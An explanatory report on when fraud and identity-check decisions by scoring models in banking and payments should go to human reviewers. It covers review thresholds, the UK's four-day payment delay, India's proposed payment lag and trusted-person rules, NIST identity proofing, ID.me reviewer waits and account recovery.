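# Human review of uncertain or irreversible AI-driven decisions in finance and identity checks

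## What is being decided, and when it cannot be undone

Banks, payment companies and identity-checking services receive far more cases than their staff could read. A case may be a transfer, a card purchase, a loan application or a photograph of a passport. A statistical model trained on past cases makes the first and usually the only decision on each one. A small share of cases goes from the model to a reviewer, a person who decides them for the institution, and this handover is called deferral. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives 5% as an example of that share for fraud checks on online purchases. Reviewer capacity, the number of cases a team can decide in a given time, limits how many can be deferred. Reviewers are still worth their cost on some cases because they learn a new pattern from a handful of examples and know things that are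 missing from the model's data.

Whether a case should go to a human reviewer depends partly on how likely the model is to be wrong and how fully a wrong decision could be repaired afterwards. These two properties are easy to confuse, and a single bank transfer can be both uncertain and hard to undo.

### One transfer, from score to outcome

Suppose a couple buying a house in England receive an email from their solicitor with the account details for a £45,000 deposit. On a Friday afternoon, one of them enters the payment in her banking app. The bank's model compares it with her past payments, detects a new payee and an unusually large sum, and returns a risk score, an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The score is 71 on a scale from 0 to 99, which is above this bank's limit for letting payments through without human review. The system raises an alert (a case flagged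 for attention) and holds the payment at a review gate, a point in the workflow where an action waits for a person's decision.

The reviewer reads the score and the reasons for the alert, then rings the customer. She says the account details came by email, with a note that the solicitor's firm had changed banks. He asks her to ring the solicitor on the number printed on an old letter. If the solicitor confirms the change, the reviewer releases the payment and the alert was a false positive, a legitimate case that the system flagged. If the solicitor knows nothing about it, the reviewer refuses the payment and the couple keep their money. The reviewer may also make a mistake, either releasing a fraudulent payment or refusing a legitimate one. If he doesn't reach the case before the hold runs out, the bank applies the default on expiry, a release or refusal that it chose in advance.

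An instant payment cannot be undone once it is released. *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025) covers 21 months of immediate payments on Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, which Pay.UK operates. The receiving bank gave a final acceptance or rejection for every payment, within a guideline of at most 10 to 15 seconds, and only 0.2% were rejected. Payments on the two American instant systems, FedNow and RTP, are also irrevocable, for sums of up to $10 million, according to Benton (2025) in *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services*.

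If a criminal wrote that email, the couple's case is authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the payment personally. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects figures from UK banks, includes a redirected house deposit among its examples. In unauthorised fraud, a thief uses somebody else's card or login. The UK had 3.81 million unauthorised cases in 2025, with losses of £703.4 million, or about £184 each. The 248,070 authorised cases cost £576.4 million, or about £2,300 each. Authorised cases are hard for a model to spot because little about the sender looks wrong. She is the real customer, using her own phone and the right password.

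### Two thresholds, three decisions

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) expresses the usual arrangement as a rule with a lower threshold λL and an upper threshold λH for a score S.

- If S ≤ λL, the system approves the payment.
- If λL < S < λH, the payment goes to a reviewer.
- If S ≥ λH, the system blocks the payment.

Each automatic action has its own kind of error. An approve error is a fraudulent payment that the system let through, and Deng measures its rate as the probability that a payment scoring at or below λL is fraudulent. A block error is a legitimate payment that the system stopped, and its rate is the probability that a payment scoring at or above λH is legitimate. An institution can set a different limit for each error rate. Choosing the thresholds requires a separate calculation, but widening the gap between them sends more cases to reviewers.

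Both rates are based on the number of payments, regardless of size. If a system approves one fraudulent £45,000 transfer and ten thousand honest payments of £30, its approve error rate is one in ten thousand, but the fraud makes up 13% of the money approved. Deng therefore reports a value-weighted rate alongside the count-based one, and the value-weighted rate seems more informative for irreversible actions.

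Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the payments company's documentation for merchants, describes a working version of the three bands. Scores run from 0 to 99. Stripe treats a payment scoring 75 or above as high risk and blocks it by default. A score from 65 to 74 means "elevated" risk. Stripe allows these payments by default, though merchants on some plans can send them to a review queue. If a merchant has no queue, payments in the middle band are approved by default, just like those in the lowest band.

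Most of the flagged transfers a reviewer sees are legitimate, because fraud is rare. In an invented example, 100 out of 100,000 transfers are fraudulent, and a model flags 80 of those along with one in 200 of the legitimate ones. That makes about 580 alerts, of which about 500 are false positives. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 20 missed frauds but also stop more honest customers.

Nobody can count the errors as they happen, either. Approved frauds are discovered late, through investigations, disputes and chargebacks (refunds that a customer's card issuer forces on a merchant). Errors among blocked payments are harder to count because, as Leitão and colleagues point out, a purchase can only prove fraudulent if nobody declined it. Stripe partly addresses this by altering the reported score on a small subset of payments, which helps it monitor its false positive rate. A bank that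 never lets a high-scoring payment through has much less evidence of how many legitimate payments it blocks.

### Uncertainty and irreversibility

A score of 71 indicates uncertainty, meaning the model may be wrong and more information might settle the matter. Irreversibility is how hard an error is to undo once it has been made. A case can be high in one and low in the other.

Suppose an online order for a £60 pair of shoes gets a score of 68, which leaves it unclear whether the order is fraudulent. The merchant has only reserved the money on the card and has not shipped the shoes, so if the order turns out to be fraudulent tomorrow, the merchant can cancel it with almost no harm to anyone. Now suppose a £45,000 transfer to a firm the customer has paid twice before gets a score of 2. There is good reason to be confident that the transfer is legitimate, but if the firm is a sham, the money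 is gone in seconds.

A rough measure of the risk in approving a payment is the expected unrecovered loss, p × L × (1 − r), where p is the probability of fraud, L the amount and r the recoverable share. If the £60 shoes have a p of 0.3 and an r of 0.95, the expected loss is £0.90. If the £45,000 transfer has a p of 0.002 and an r of 0.5, it is £45. These inputs are made up, but they show that the less uncertain decision can have an expected loss fifty times as large.

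Uncertain decisions and irreversible ones also need different remedies. A reviewer helps with an uncertain decision only by having information that the model lacks. Leitão and colleagues relay an argument from earlier work that where a model is unsure, the person may be just as inaccurate, in which case the reviewer's time would do more good on other cases. An irreversible decision needs time, which a pause can provide without a reviewer. The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes a one-hour lag on most transfers of ₹10,000 or more to people and small firms, during which the payer can cancel for any reason. Transfers above that size make up about 45% of reported fraud cases in India and 98.5% of their value.

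Few errors are completely irreversible, but they differ in how much of the loss someone can recover and how long they have to recover it, the reversal window. Fraud teams speak of a "golden hour" after a fraudulent transfer, before the criminal has moved the money on. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how its Recovery Asset Team works in that window, passing the details of a qualifying transfer to the receiving bank and asking it to freeze the account. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), as reported by the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026), the team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved in 3,900 incidents, or 58%. An ordinary victim's chances of recovering money are probably lower, because these figures cover only cases that were reported and reached the team, and they count money that was frozen, which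 may not have been returned.

Many victims find out too late for any of this to help. According to UK Finance, a romance scam involves 9.7 payments on average, and people sometimes need years to realise that an investment was fake. Victims got back 78% of losses to purchase scams in 2025, 67% for romance scams and 48% for investment scams. These figures combine money recovered from the criminal's account with refunds from the victim's own bank, so they don't measure recovery alone.

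The distinction matters because a refund only moves the loss from the customer to the payment firms. UK payment firms must reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud up to £85,000, and the UK is the only country with such a mandate, as Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found that firms had returned 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. The criminals kept whatever the banks had failed to freeze. US law can similarly leave the bank with the loss when a transfer is unauthorised. Benton explains that a bank may owe its customer a refund on a FedNow payment even where it has no right to get the payment back. The same transfer can be reversible for the customer and irreversible for the bank, so anyone who claims that an error "can be undone" needs to specify for whom.

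Refusing a payment or freezing an account can also cause harm that cannot be undone. If the couple's £45,000 does not reach the real solicitor on Friday, they may be unable to exchange contracts and could lose the house to another buyer, even though their money is safe. Someone whose bank freezes the account that receives their wages or benefits may miss the rent, even if they get all the money back a fortnight later. These harms are hard to measure. UK Finance counts confirmed frauds in which somebody lost money, so its count excludes legitimate payments that banks refused.

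The Reserve Bank of India's proposal allows for urgency by letting the payer override the lag for a particular payment. The Bank concedes that a fraudster can talk the victim into using the override, which a criminal can do by making the payment seem urgent.

### Review before the action, after it, and on appeal

The reviewer in the house-deposit case acted before the money moved. Card payments make this easy because the card issuer first authorises the amount and the merchant captures it later. Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* describes a queue for reviewing payments between those two steps. Cancelling a payment at that stage releases the authorisation, and there is nothing to refund.

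However, much of what companies call review happens after the decision has taken effect. Stripe's *Review payments* says that payments in the queue have typically gone through already. The reviewer can approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and report it as fraud. PayPal (2026) describes a similar queue, where approval leaves the payment as it was. This works well for a shop that ships physical goods, because the parcel has not left yet and the payment can still be reversed. Even then, a completed refund is permanent, so a merchant who refunds an honest customer by mistake has to ask for a new payment.

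After an instant transfer, there is no shipment of goods to stop, so a later reviewer can only try to recover the money or decide who bears the loss. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, UK firms close 82% of reimbursement claims within five business days. Though that is quick for a claim, it is very slow for recovering money that may leave the criminal's account within an hour.

Most money-laundering alerts also get this later kind of review. Laundering means moving the proceeds of crime through accounts until their origin is hard to trace, and banks watch for patterns that suggest it, such as £45,000 arriving in a new account and leaving in nine pieces the same afternoon. If the couple had paid an impostor, the receiving bank might have seen this pattern. Its reviewer must decide whether the pattern is suspicious enough to report to the authorities. A criminal keeps a working account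 if the reviewer wrongly closes the alert, but an honest customer can lose theirs if the reviewer wrongly pursues it. In many countries the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, which makes the decision difficult to contest.

An appeal begins when the person affected asks someone to look at a decision again. Under the UK's procedures for payments sent in error, for instance, a dissatisfied customer complains to the bank first and can then go to the independent Financial Ombudsman Service, according to Finextra's *UK consumers to get redress for mobile and online payments*. Appeals give a lopsided sample of a system's mistakes, because honest customers whose payments the bank blocked have a reason to complain, if they know whom to ask, while a fraudster whose payment went through will not report it. An appeal can also succeed too late to undo the harm. If a customer lost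 a house purchase because the bank blocked the payment, winning the appeal three weeks later does not restore the purchase.

A customer who taps "confirm" in a banking app is an approver, someone who must consent before the action goes ahead, rather than a reviewer in the sense used here. In authorised push payment fraud, the criminal has already obtained her consent. Asking her again helps only if it gives her new information, as the reviewer's suggestion to ring the solicitor did. UK Finance notes that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings.

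A second approver may do better. The Reserve Bank of India proposes that customers aged 70 and over, and customers with disabilities, name a "trusted person" who must also authenticate transfers above ₹50,000. That person is unlikely to be under the same pressure as the account holder, but has no legal interest in the account and might be out of reach when the payment is due. In Ireland's weaker version, the bank can contact the trusted person when it suspects fraud, but that person has no say in the decision.

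## Stopping a payment before the money is gone

The reviewer who phoned the couple about their £45,000 deposit could help them only because the money was still in their account. The bank had placed a hold, a pause on a payment while somebody checks or reconsiders it. Banks can place a hold at three stages of a transfer: before the payer's bank debits the payer's account, between the debit and the credit to the payee's bank, and at the payee's bank before the payee can spend the money. The point of no return, after which nobody can undo the transfer without a large loss, usually comes when the payee withdraws the money or sends it on.

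Before the debit, the payer can cancel the payment or her bank can refuse it, and either way she keeps all her money. The payer and her bank can still act between debit and credit, but on an instant system that stage lasts seconds unless a rule extends it. Once the money reaches the payee's bank, the payer's bank can only ask that bank for help. The payee's bank knows little about the payer, and its own customer is expecting the money. The payer can recover only what the payee has not yet moved.

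In 2023, 98% of authorised push payment fraud in Britain went through Faster Payments, a fast bank transfer system, according to a government memorandum reproduced by Better Regulation.

### Before the debit: the UK's four business days

UK law normally gives a bank until the end of the next business day to deliver a payment, even though Faster Payments takes seconds. Regulations from HM Treasury (2024) created an exception, in force since 30 October 2024, for payments that seem to result from a third party's fraud or dishonesty. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms use it, and the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the two conditions:

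- The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer lies behind the payment order.
- It establishes those grounds by the end of the business day after it received the order.

If both conditions are met, the bank can delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. The couple's bank received theirs on a Friday, so it must form its suspicion by the end of Monday to get the extra time, and then has until the end of Thursday to decide. The exception covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer starts, so it excludes card payments that a merchant starts. Larger companies can agree with their bank to opt out.

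Officials often describe the limit in hours, which can mislead. In *Payments* (Blake, 2026), a written parliamentary answer, Treasury minister Rachel Blake gave it as an additional 72 hours. The Reserve Bank of India omitted the word "additional" when describing the British rule. For an order received on a Wednesday, the fourth business day is the following Tuesday, but 72 hours from the ordinary Thursday deadline would end on Sunday.

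The evidence test requires more than speculation but less than knowledge. The FCA wants an objective factual basis, for which a bank can use its own intelligence and its fraud-detection technology. The FCA treats an unusual payment as a reason to enquire further, not as suspicious in itself, because people with steady habits sometimes make odd payments and many customers have erratic accounts for good reasons.

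The couple's payment is unusual because it is very large and goes to a new payee, but most people who buy a house make a payment like that. The email saying that the solicitor's firm had changed banks is a much better reason for suspicion, and the reviewer learned of it only by phoning. A bank that relied on the score of 71 alone would probably struggle to justify a delay of three more days, so somebody has to make the phone call before Monday night.

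The FCA drafted a list of risk factors to help with this judgement. Most respondents who commented on the list wanted it changed or removed, saying it would go out of date and might lead firms to delay any payment that matched an entry. Others supported it as a protection for legitimate payments. The FCA removed the list, which leaves more to each bank's judgement and probably makes outcomes less consistent between banks.

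A bank can use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who might help it decide, such as the payee's bank or the police. It must make the payment as soon as it is satisfied, and cannot adopt a policy of waiting until the fourth day. It must tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from her by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects her of complicity or the law forbids telling her. The FCA thinks the money should stay in her account and earn interest, though she cannot spend it during the delay.

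The regulations set no default outcome for a payment when the delay expires. Firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious at the end of the fourth day but had learned nothing new, and it answered that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. The bank therefore has to choose between making the payment and refusing it. Even a refusal may not protect the money, because a customer who trusts the fraudster can pay from an account elsewhere. The FCA confirmed that banks may try to dissuade the customer from sending the money by another route, which may matter more than the refusal.

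If the delay costs the payer interest or charges, such as a late fee on a credit card bill, the bank must cover them. HM Treasury applied this duty whether or not the bank eventually makes the payment. The FCA reads the duty as excluding wider losses, such as a missed investment opportunity. If the couple lost the house because of a mistaken delay, that would presumably count as a wider loss.

This gives banks a fairly strong reason to delay when in doubt. A mistaken delay may cost the bank a late fee, while a mistaken release can cost it a refund of up to £85,000. The government's estimates, reviewed in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), reflect this difference. Of an estimated net benefit of £87.7 million, £86.3 million was refunds that payment firms would no longer have to make. The remaining £1.4 million was the excess, up to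 £100 a claim, that victims would no longer pay.

The evidence test has to filter out many false alarms, because alerts are far more common than frauds. UK Finance estimated that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments raise a potential fraud alert, or 0.04% to 0.24% of all payments. (The Treasury's first version gave 16 to 27 million, which the RPC attributes to a spreadsheet error.) The Treasury's best estimate was 0.12%, or about 8 million alerts. There were just over 230,000 authorised push payment scams in 2023. If the 8 million is a yearly figure, as it appears to be, there are about 35 alerts for every scam. Some scams involve several payments, but most of these alerts must still be false positives.

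It is hard to tell how well the rule is working. Asked about this on 11 June 2026, Blake said that payment firms decide case by case whether to use the delay, and that the Treasury regularly discussed the effectiveness of policy with the FCA but did not collect data on it. The RPC had already rated the monitoring plan "weak" in August 2024 and asked for detail on what data the government would collect.

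Firms should have the data, though, because the FCA expects them to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the payment's value, whether the bank completed or refused it, and whether the payer was vulnerable. The FCA planned to gather figures through ordinary supervision and later consult on a permanent scheme. The proportion of delayed payments that banks went on to complete would be especially useful. It would give a rough upper limit on how many fraudulent payments the delay failed to stop and a rough idea of how many honest customers it held up.

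### Between debit and credit: India's one-hour lag

The Reserve Bank of India proposed a different kind of hold in April 2026. Reports of digital payment fraud in India had risen from 260,000 in 2021, worth ₹5.5 billion, to 2.8 million in 2025, worth ₹229 billion, so the average reported fraud grew from about ₹21,000 to ₹82,000. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports rose by about a sixth, but their total value barely changed.

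Under the proposed delay on transfers of ₹10,000 or more, the bank would provisionally debit the customer's account and give her an hour to cancel. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could explain its suspicion and ask her to confirm, but it would make the payment if she still wanted to go ahead. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt.

The threshold looks well placed. If the 2025 frauds matched the Reserve Bank's general figures, with 45% of cases and 98.5% of the value above the threshold, the average fraud was about ₹179,000 above it and about ₹2,200 below it. Exempting small payments would therefore spare many everyday transfers with little loss of protection. However, these figures describe fraud before any threshold existed. A criminal who knew the rule could ask for several payments of ₹9,900, and closing that gap would require some limit on each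 customer's cumulative payments.

Under the Reserve Bank of India's proposal, a payer could override the lag for one urgent payment or whitelist a payee, which exempts all payments to that payee. A fraudster can talk a victim into either, but whitelisting seems the more serious weakness because every later payment to the account then goes through immediately. Romance scams in the UK involve almost ten payments on average, so most of the money may be lost in the later payments. One fix would be to delay when new exemptions take effect, much as banks in Singapore impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain risky actions.

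After the consultation, the Reserve Bank left the lag out of the draft rules it published on 23 November 2026 (Panda, 2026, *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*). The April paper had listed several objections to the lag, including the cost of changing bank systems, the conflict with the purpose of instant payments, and customer confusion about why some payments were delayed.

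The draft relies on controls that customers set themselves. They could cap their payments, turn off individual payment channels or use a "stop switch" to block all future payments they initiate. The switch would not recover a payment already made, but it would help a victim who became suspicious before making a second one.

The trusted person from the April paper remains, but the arrangement is now voluntary for any customer instead of mandatory for those aged 70 and over. The customer would choose the amount above which that person must approve a transfer. According to Panda, the trusted person would have one hour to respond, and the bank would reject the transfer if they did not. The arrangement would not cover transfers through the Unified Payments Interface, one of India's instant payment systems, so a fraudster could avoid the check by using that system.

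These rules are not in force yet. The Reserve Bank invited comments until 14 December 2026, and the rules would start on 1 July 2027 if it finalises them, according to Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud* (2026).

### At the payee's bank

A receiving bank in the UK must normally make money available to its customer immediately after the credit arrives. The 2024 regulations did not change that duty. But in the FCA's view, a bank is not liable for holding the money back if releasing it would breach the laws on money laundering or terrorist financing, or if the officer responsible for judging this cannot yet do so for reasons outside the bank's control, for example because they are waiting for information from the payer's bank.

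The receiving bank has no fixed limit on how many days it can hold a payment. The FCA expects it to act as quickly as practicable and to release the money once it concludes that it can legally do so. The payer's bank could therefore hold a payment for up to four business days, and the payee's bank could then hold it again. One respondent asked for a clearer framework for these combined delays, but others thought they were unlikely, and the FCA left its guidance unchanged.

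The two banks could avoid much of this duplication by sharing what they know. The payer's bank can speak to the possible victim, and the payee's bank can see whether the receiving account is new or whether money passes straight through it. An earlier FCA draft said banks "should" share this information, but the FCA softened this to encouragement after respondents said the industry lacked a legal framework and a shared platform for doing so at the moment of payment.

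In April, the Reserve Bank of India had proposed a stricter hold at this stage. Each bank would set a ceiling on yearly credits to an ordinary account, no higher than ₹2.5 million unless the customer had shown a genuine need for more. Money above the ceiling would appear only as a "shadow credit", which the customer could see but not use. If the customer could not satisfy the bank within about 30 days that the payment was genuine, the bank would return the money to the sender.

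The ceiling would protect victims who had not yet noticed the fraud, which a one-hour lag cannot do. It would also delay honest people with an unusual year, such as someone who has just sold a flat, and criminals could spread the proceeds over more accounts. Panda notes that the November draft omits it as well.

The European Union is moving the other way, towards more duties for the payee's bank. Its new Payment Services Regulation will require receiving firms to freeze payments flagged as suspicious, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. Banks at both ends will also have to monitor transactions in real time, consultants from msg for banking said in a webinar covered in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). They thought monitoring on the payee's side was the larger gap at most institutions. A bank that fails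 to monitor may face consequences when a customer claims a refund, according to a legal summary in Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Such summaries are weak evidence for the details that matter most here, such as how long a freeze may last and what evidence a bank needs to impose one.

According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament's economic committee backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, a plenary vote is provisionally set for 14 December 2026, and the main fraud provisions would start to apply between about November 2028 and January 2029. A bank will owe a customer a full refund if a fraudster impersonated the bank and the customer promptly reports the fraud, including to the police. This refund right does not cover investment or romance scams. A European bank will therefore have less to lose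 than a British one by releasing a payment to a romance fraudster, and perhaps less reason to have someone review it.

### Recalling a payment

If every hold fails, the payer's bank can ask the payee's bank to return the money, which is called a recall. On the American instant systems, this request may not be binding. Card networks have a chargeback process for disputes with merchants, but the Reserve Bank of India notes that transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard. It describes the remedies available to Indian victims as slow and uncertain, with low recovery rates.

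According to European regulators' figures relayed by The Paypers, fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area came to €2.5 billion in 2024, up 24% on the year before, and users bore around 85% of the losses, or roughly €2.1 billion. The other 15% includes losses that banks absorbed, so it is not the success rate of recalls. The FBI team's figure of 58% is closer to a recovery rate, though it counts money frozen, not money returned.

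### A reviewer's hold and a customer's pause

The British delay and the Indian lag both buy time, but they use it differently. In the UK, a reviewer investigates one suspicious payment, and the bank decides. In India, every payer above the threshold would have had an hour to think again, and the payer would have decided. The arrangements also differ in what happens if nobody acts:

| Arrangement | Longest pause | Who decides | If nobody acts |
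|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | End of the fourth business day | Payer's bank | No automatic outcome: the bank must pay or refuse |
| Indian one-hour lag (April proposal only) | One hour | Payer | The bank pays |
| Indian trusted person (November draft) | One hour | Trusted person, subject to the bank's fraud controls | The bank rejects the payment |
| Indian shadow credit (April proposal only) | About 30 days | Payee's bank | The bank returns the money |

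Pausing a payment so the customer can cancel it is much cheaper than having staff review it. Once a bank has built the software to queue and cancel payments, pausing each extra one costs almost nothing. Staff would need more than 1.3 million hours to review 8 million British alerts at ten minutes each. A pause also requires no evidence of fraud, so it can catch a fraud that the model gave a risk score of only 2.

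But an hour's delay helps only if the payer can work out alone that something is wrong. The Reserve Bank of India argues that a delay breaks the psychological pressure a fraudster relies on. This is plausible when a caller pretends to be the police and insists on payment within minutes, but less so when the victim has trusted the fraudster for months. In the house-deposit case, an hour's wait would probably not have helped, because the couple had no reason to doubt the email until the reviewer suggested ringing the solicitor on an old number.

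There seems to be a good case for using both a short pause on most large payments to new payees and a reviewer for the few where the bank has something to tell the customer. The pause slightly inconveniences a great many customers, while a reviewer's hold can be expensive for a small number of honest ones.

Delaying a payment can cost the customer money. In New Zealand, a customer asked his bank to transfer NZ$500,000 so that he could buy gold, and the bank refused because it feared a scam. He complained that the exchange rate had moved during the delay and that he had to pay more for the gold. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme, which handles complaints against the country's banks, found that the bank was entitled to refuse the payment while it checked for fraud, and did not uphold his complaint about the delay.

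He did accept NZ$1,500 from the bank for how it had explained the delays. That is 0.3% of the transfer, and a 1% price move would have cost him NZ$5,000. He would probably have done no better in the UK, where the bank's liability for a delay is limited to interest and charges.

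## Human review when accounts are opened, recovered or closed

An error when a bank opens an account, restores access to it or closes it can do much more damage than a wrong decision about one payment. The bank has to decide whether a customer is who she claims to be when she opens the account, and again if she loses her phone or forgets her password. It relies on that decision later, for example when it phones her about a suspicious payment. Closing the account takes away everything she uses it for.

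### Opening an account

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency writes mainly for federal services, divide the work of proving identity into three steps:

1. **Resolution.** The applicant gives her name, date of birth, address and a government number, along with one or two identity documents, so that the service can tell her apart from everybody else.
2. **Validation.** The service checks that the documents are genuine and compares her details with a reliable source, such as a state's driving licence records.
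3. **Verification.** The service checks that the documents belong to her, often by comparing her face with the photo on one of them.

She can do all of this at home on her phone without dealing with anyone. Software examines a live image of her driving licence for tampering and compares the printed details with the barcode. Another program compares her selfie with the licence photo. A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a mask or a picture on a screen. Background fraud checks may reveal that her phone number moved to a new device yesterday, or that the person named on the licence is dead.

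NIST limits how often these checks may go wrong, and the limits differ enormously:

| Check | Genuine applicants wrongly failed | Fakes or impostors wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Up to 10% | Up to 10% |
| Face match with the document photo | Up to 1% | Up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Liveness | – | Under 7% |
| Search for the same face on other accounts | Up to 1 in 1,000 | – |

If the document check and the face match each wrongly rejected people as often as NIST allows, about 11% of genuine applicants would fail at least one of them. This assumes that the errors are independent and that applicants get one attempt at each check. Real products may do better, but a service that offers no way past a failed check could be turning away many honest people.

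The face match is strong against a thief who holds somebody else's genuine licence, but it can't catch one who puts his own photo on a forged licence in the victim's name, because his face matches the photo. The data match may not stop him either, since the victim's details are real. The document check is then the main obstacle, and it may pass one fake in ten. A service can remove much of this risk by comparing the selfie with the photo held by the authority that issued the licence, which NIST permits.

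NIST recommends sending applicants who fail an automated check to a "trusted referee", a reviewer with the training and authority to make exceptions. (A trusted referee acts for the service, whereas the customer chooses the "trusted person" in the Indian proposals.) These applicants might include people whose face match failed, whose surname recently changed or who have no passport because they are homeless. For duplicate-account searches, NIST requires a person to confirm the match before the service refuses an applicant. Without this rule, a service with a million applicants and one false match per thousand searches would turn away up to 1,000 people because they resemble another customer, such as a twin (NIST's example).

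The referee sees the applicant and her documents in person or on video. If she failed a fraud check, the service must also give the referee a summary of the results. If her name or address has changed, the referee looks at further evidence of the change. If no reliable record of her exists, the referee can compare her other papers with her strongest document. Some services also let her bring someone to vouch for her. That person must first prove their own identity to at least the same standard.

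The referee also has to watch for distress or confusion, because a criminal may be coaching a genuine applicant from off camera. In an injection attack, a criminal feeds forged video into the connection between the camera and the service. NIST warns that every kind of remote check is vulnerable to this in some way. It requires reviewers on video calls to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face, because this may expose flaws in forged video.

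NIST requires services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from inferring which of their details matched official records, since a thief could use that information to correct a stolen identity. The precaution is sensible, but an honest applicant with an out-of-date address may struggle to work out why she failed, which makes it more important that she can reach a person.

Enrolment, when the service creates the account and attaches a login to it, is the step that is hard to undo. NIST requires the service to notify the applicant afterwards at a validated address or phone number, with instructions for disputing the application. Someone who has been impersonated can then object early, if the message reaches them and not the impostor.

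### How one identity error spreads

An impostor who passes the identity check gets a real account. A fraud model that compares his payments with the account's history finds nothing unusual, because he made the earlier payments too. He can borrow in the victim's name, or receive money from dozens of scams and pass it on.

The expected loss from accepting an impostor depends on everything he can do before somebody notices. In an invented example, one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, and each impostor causes £20,000 of losses over the life of an account, so the expected loss is £20 for each account opened. If the bank looked only at a first payment of £50, it would estimate the loss at 5p per account and conclude that a careful review was a waste of money.

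A genuine person who fails an identity check loses access to every service that depends on it. Without a bank account, she may have nowhere to receive her wages. Trying another company may not help, because many organisations buy their checks from the same few suppliers, and software that rejected her worn licence once will probably reject it again. Some groups may fail more often than others. NIST allows the error rate for any group defined by sex, age or skin tone to be up to 25% higher than the rate for the whole population.

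### Waiting for a referee

During the pandemic, many American states hired ID.me, a private company, to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. Its software compared a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Between 10% and 15% of users could not complete the automated process, and ID.me sent them to a video call with its staff.

Those calls became a bottleneck. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), a statement from the Democratic chairs of two congressional committees, reports waiting times from ID.me's data. In April 2021, the average wait was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where the company checked benefit claimants. It was nearly six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota.

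In New Jersey it was six minutes. The state had also hired another company that let people prove their identity in person, and the chairs credit this for the difference. They may be right, but one state is weak evidence, because New Jersey could have differed in other ways, such as how many people were claiming that month.

ID.me had removed the option to book an appointment because it was "hindering efficiency". Appointments can leave reviewers idle when someone misses one, whereas a long queue keeps reviewers busy all day but makes claimants wait. About 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021 and 23% had no desktop or laptop computer. Someone using a shared library computer may be unable to wait four hours for a call.

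The chairs also accused ID.me of understating the waits to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, which was considering a contract. ID.me had said at a meeting in April 2021 that they were "about 2 hours as of today". One day's figure isn't strictly comparable with a monthly average, but it would have misled the tax authority about the waits claimants faced that month.

The amount of delay worth tolerating depends partly on how much fraud the check prevents, and estimates of fraud vary widely. ID.me's chief executive said in June 2021 that fraudulent unemployment claims had cost more than $400 billion. The Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.7 billion of potential fraud from claims data, though its broader estimate of improper payments was $163 billion. The chairs called ID.me's figure baseless, and the company replied that this was premature while government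 audits continued, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Even if ID.me was right, that would justify a strict check, but not having too few people to help those who failed it.

### Regaining access

If the woman who paid the house deposit loses her phone and installs the banking app on a new one, she may find that she can't log in. To the bank, she looks very much like a thief who has stolen her password and wants to move her account to his own phone.

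A typical bank might send a code to the phone number or email address it has on record for a customer, then compare a new selfie with the photo from when she opened the account. A code sent to the phone number is weak evidence if a thief has persuaded the phone company to transfer the number to him, so NIST recommends checking for recent transfers. NIST also bars services from verifying identity with questions about personal history, although they may still use such questions as an additional fraud check.

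A recent phone number transfer, a failed face match or a change of email address the day before would each be a good reason to involve a reviewer. The reviewer can consider these together with the original documents, if the bank kept them, and call the old number. NIST lets each service decide when a customer must prove her identity again, such as during account recovery, but requires the service to document its policy. The service must also offer a way to resolve complaints about recovering an account after a scam.

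Replacing the contact details is the dangerous step in account recovery. Once a thief's phone number is on the account, the bank's warnings go to him, and the real customer may fail the next check because her details no longer match. A bank can reduce this risk by sending a warning to the old number and email address before it starts using the new ones.

A bank can also restrict an account temporarily. According to the Reserve Bank of India, Singapore has a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important credentials or makes a first transfer to a new payee. During that time, the bank may suspend or limit payments out of the account.

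The delay after a reset is useful because a thief needs to move the money before the customer notices. The customer mostly needs her account back and can often wait until the next day to make a large payment. The bank can impose the delay without a reviewer or evidence of fraud, as with India's proposed one-hour lag. Limiting payments also seems better than suspending them, since she could still make small ones, such as buying a train ticket home.

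But twelve hours is short. If a thief resets the credentials at 10 p.m., the period can end at 10 a.m., and the customer may have been asleep for most of it. The delay also doesn't help if every warning goes to the thief. A bank could keep the restrictions in place until the customer confirms the change through an old device or contact address, and have a reviewer handle the cases of customers who can't.

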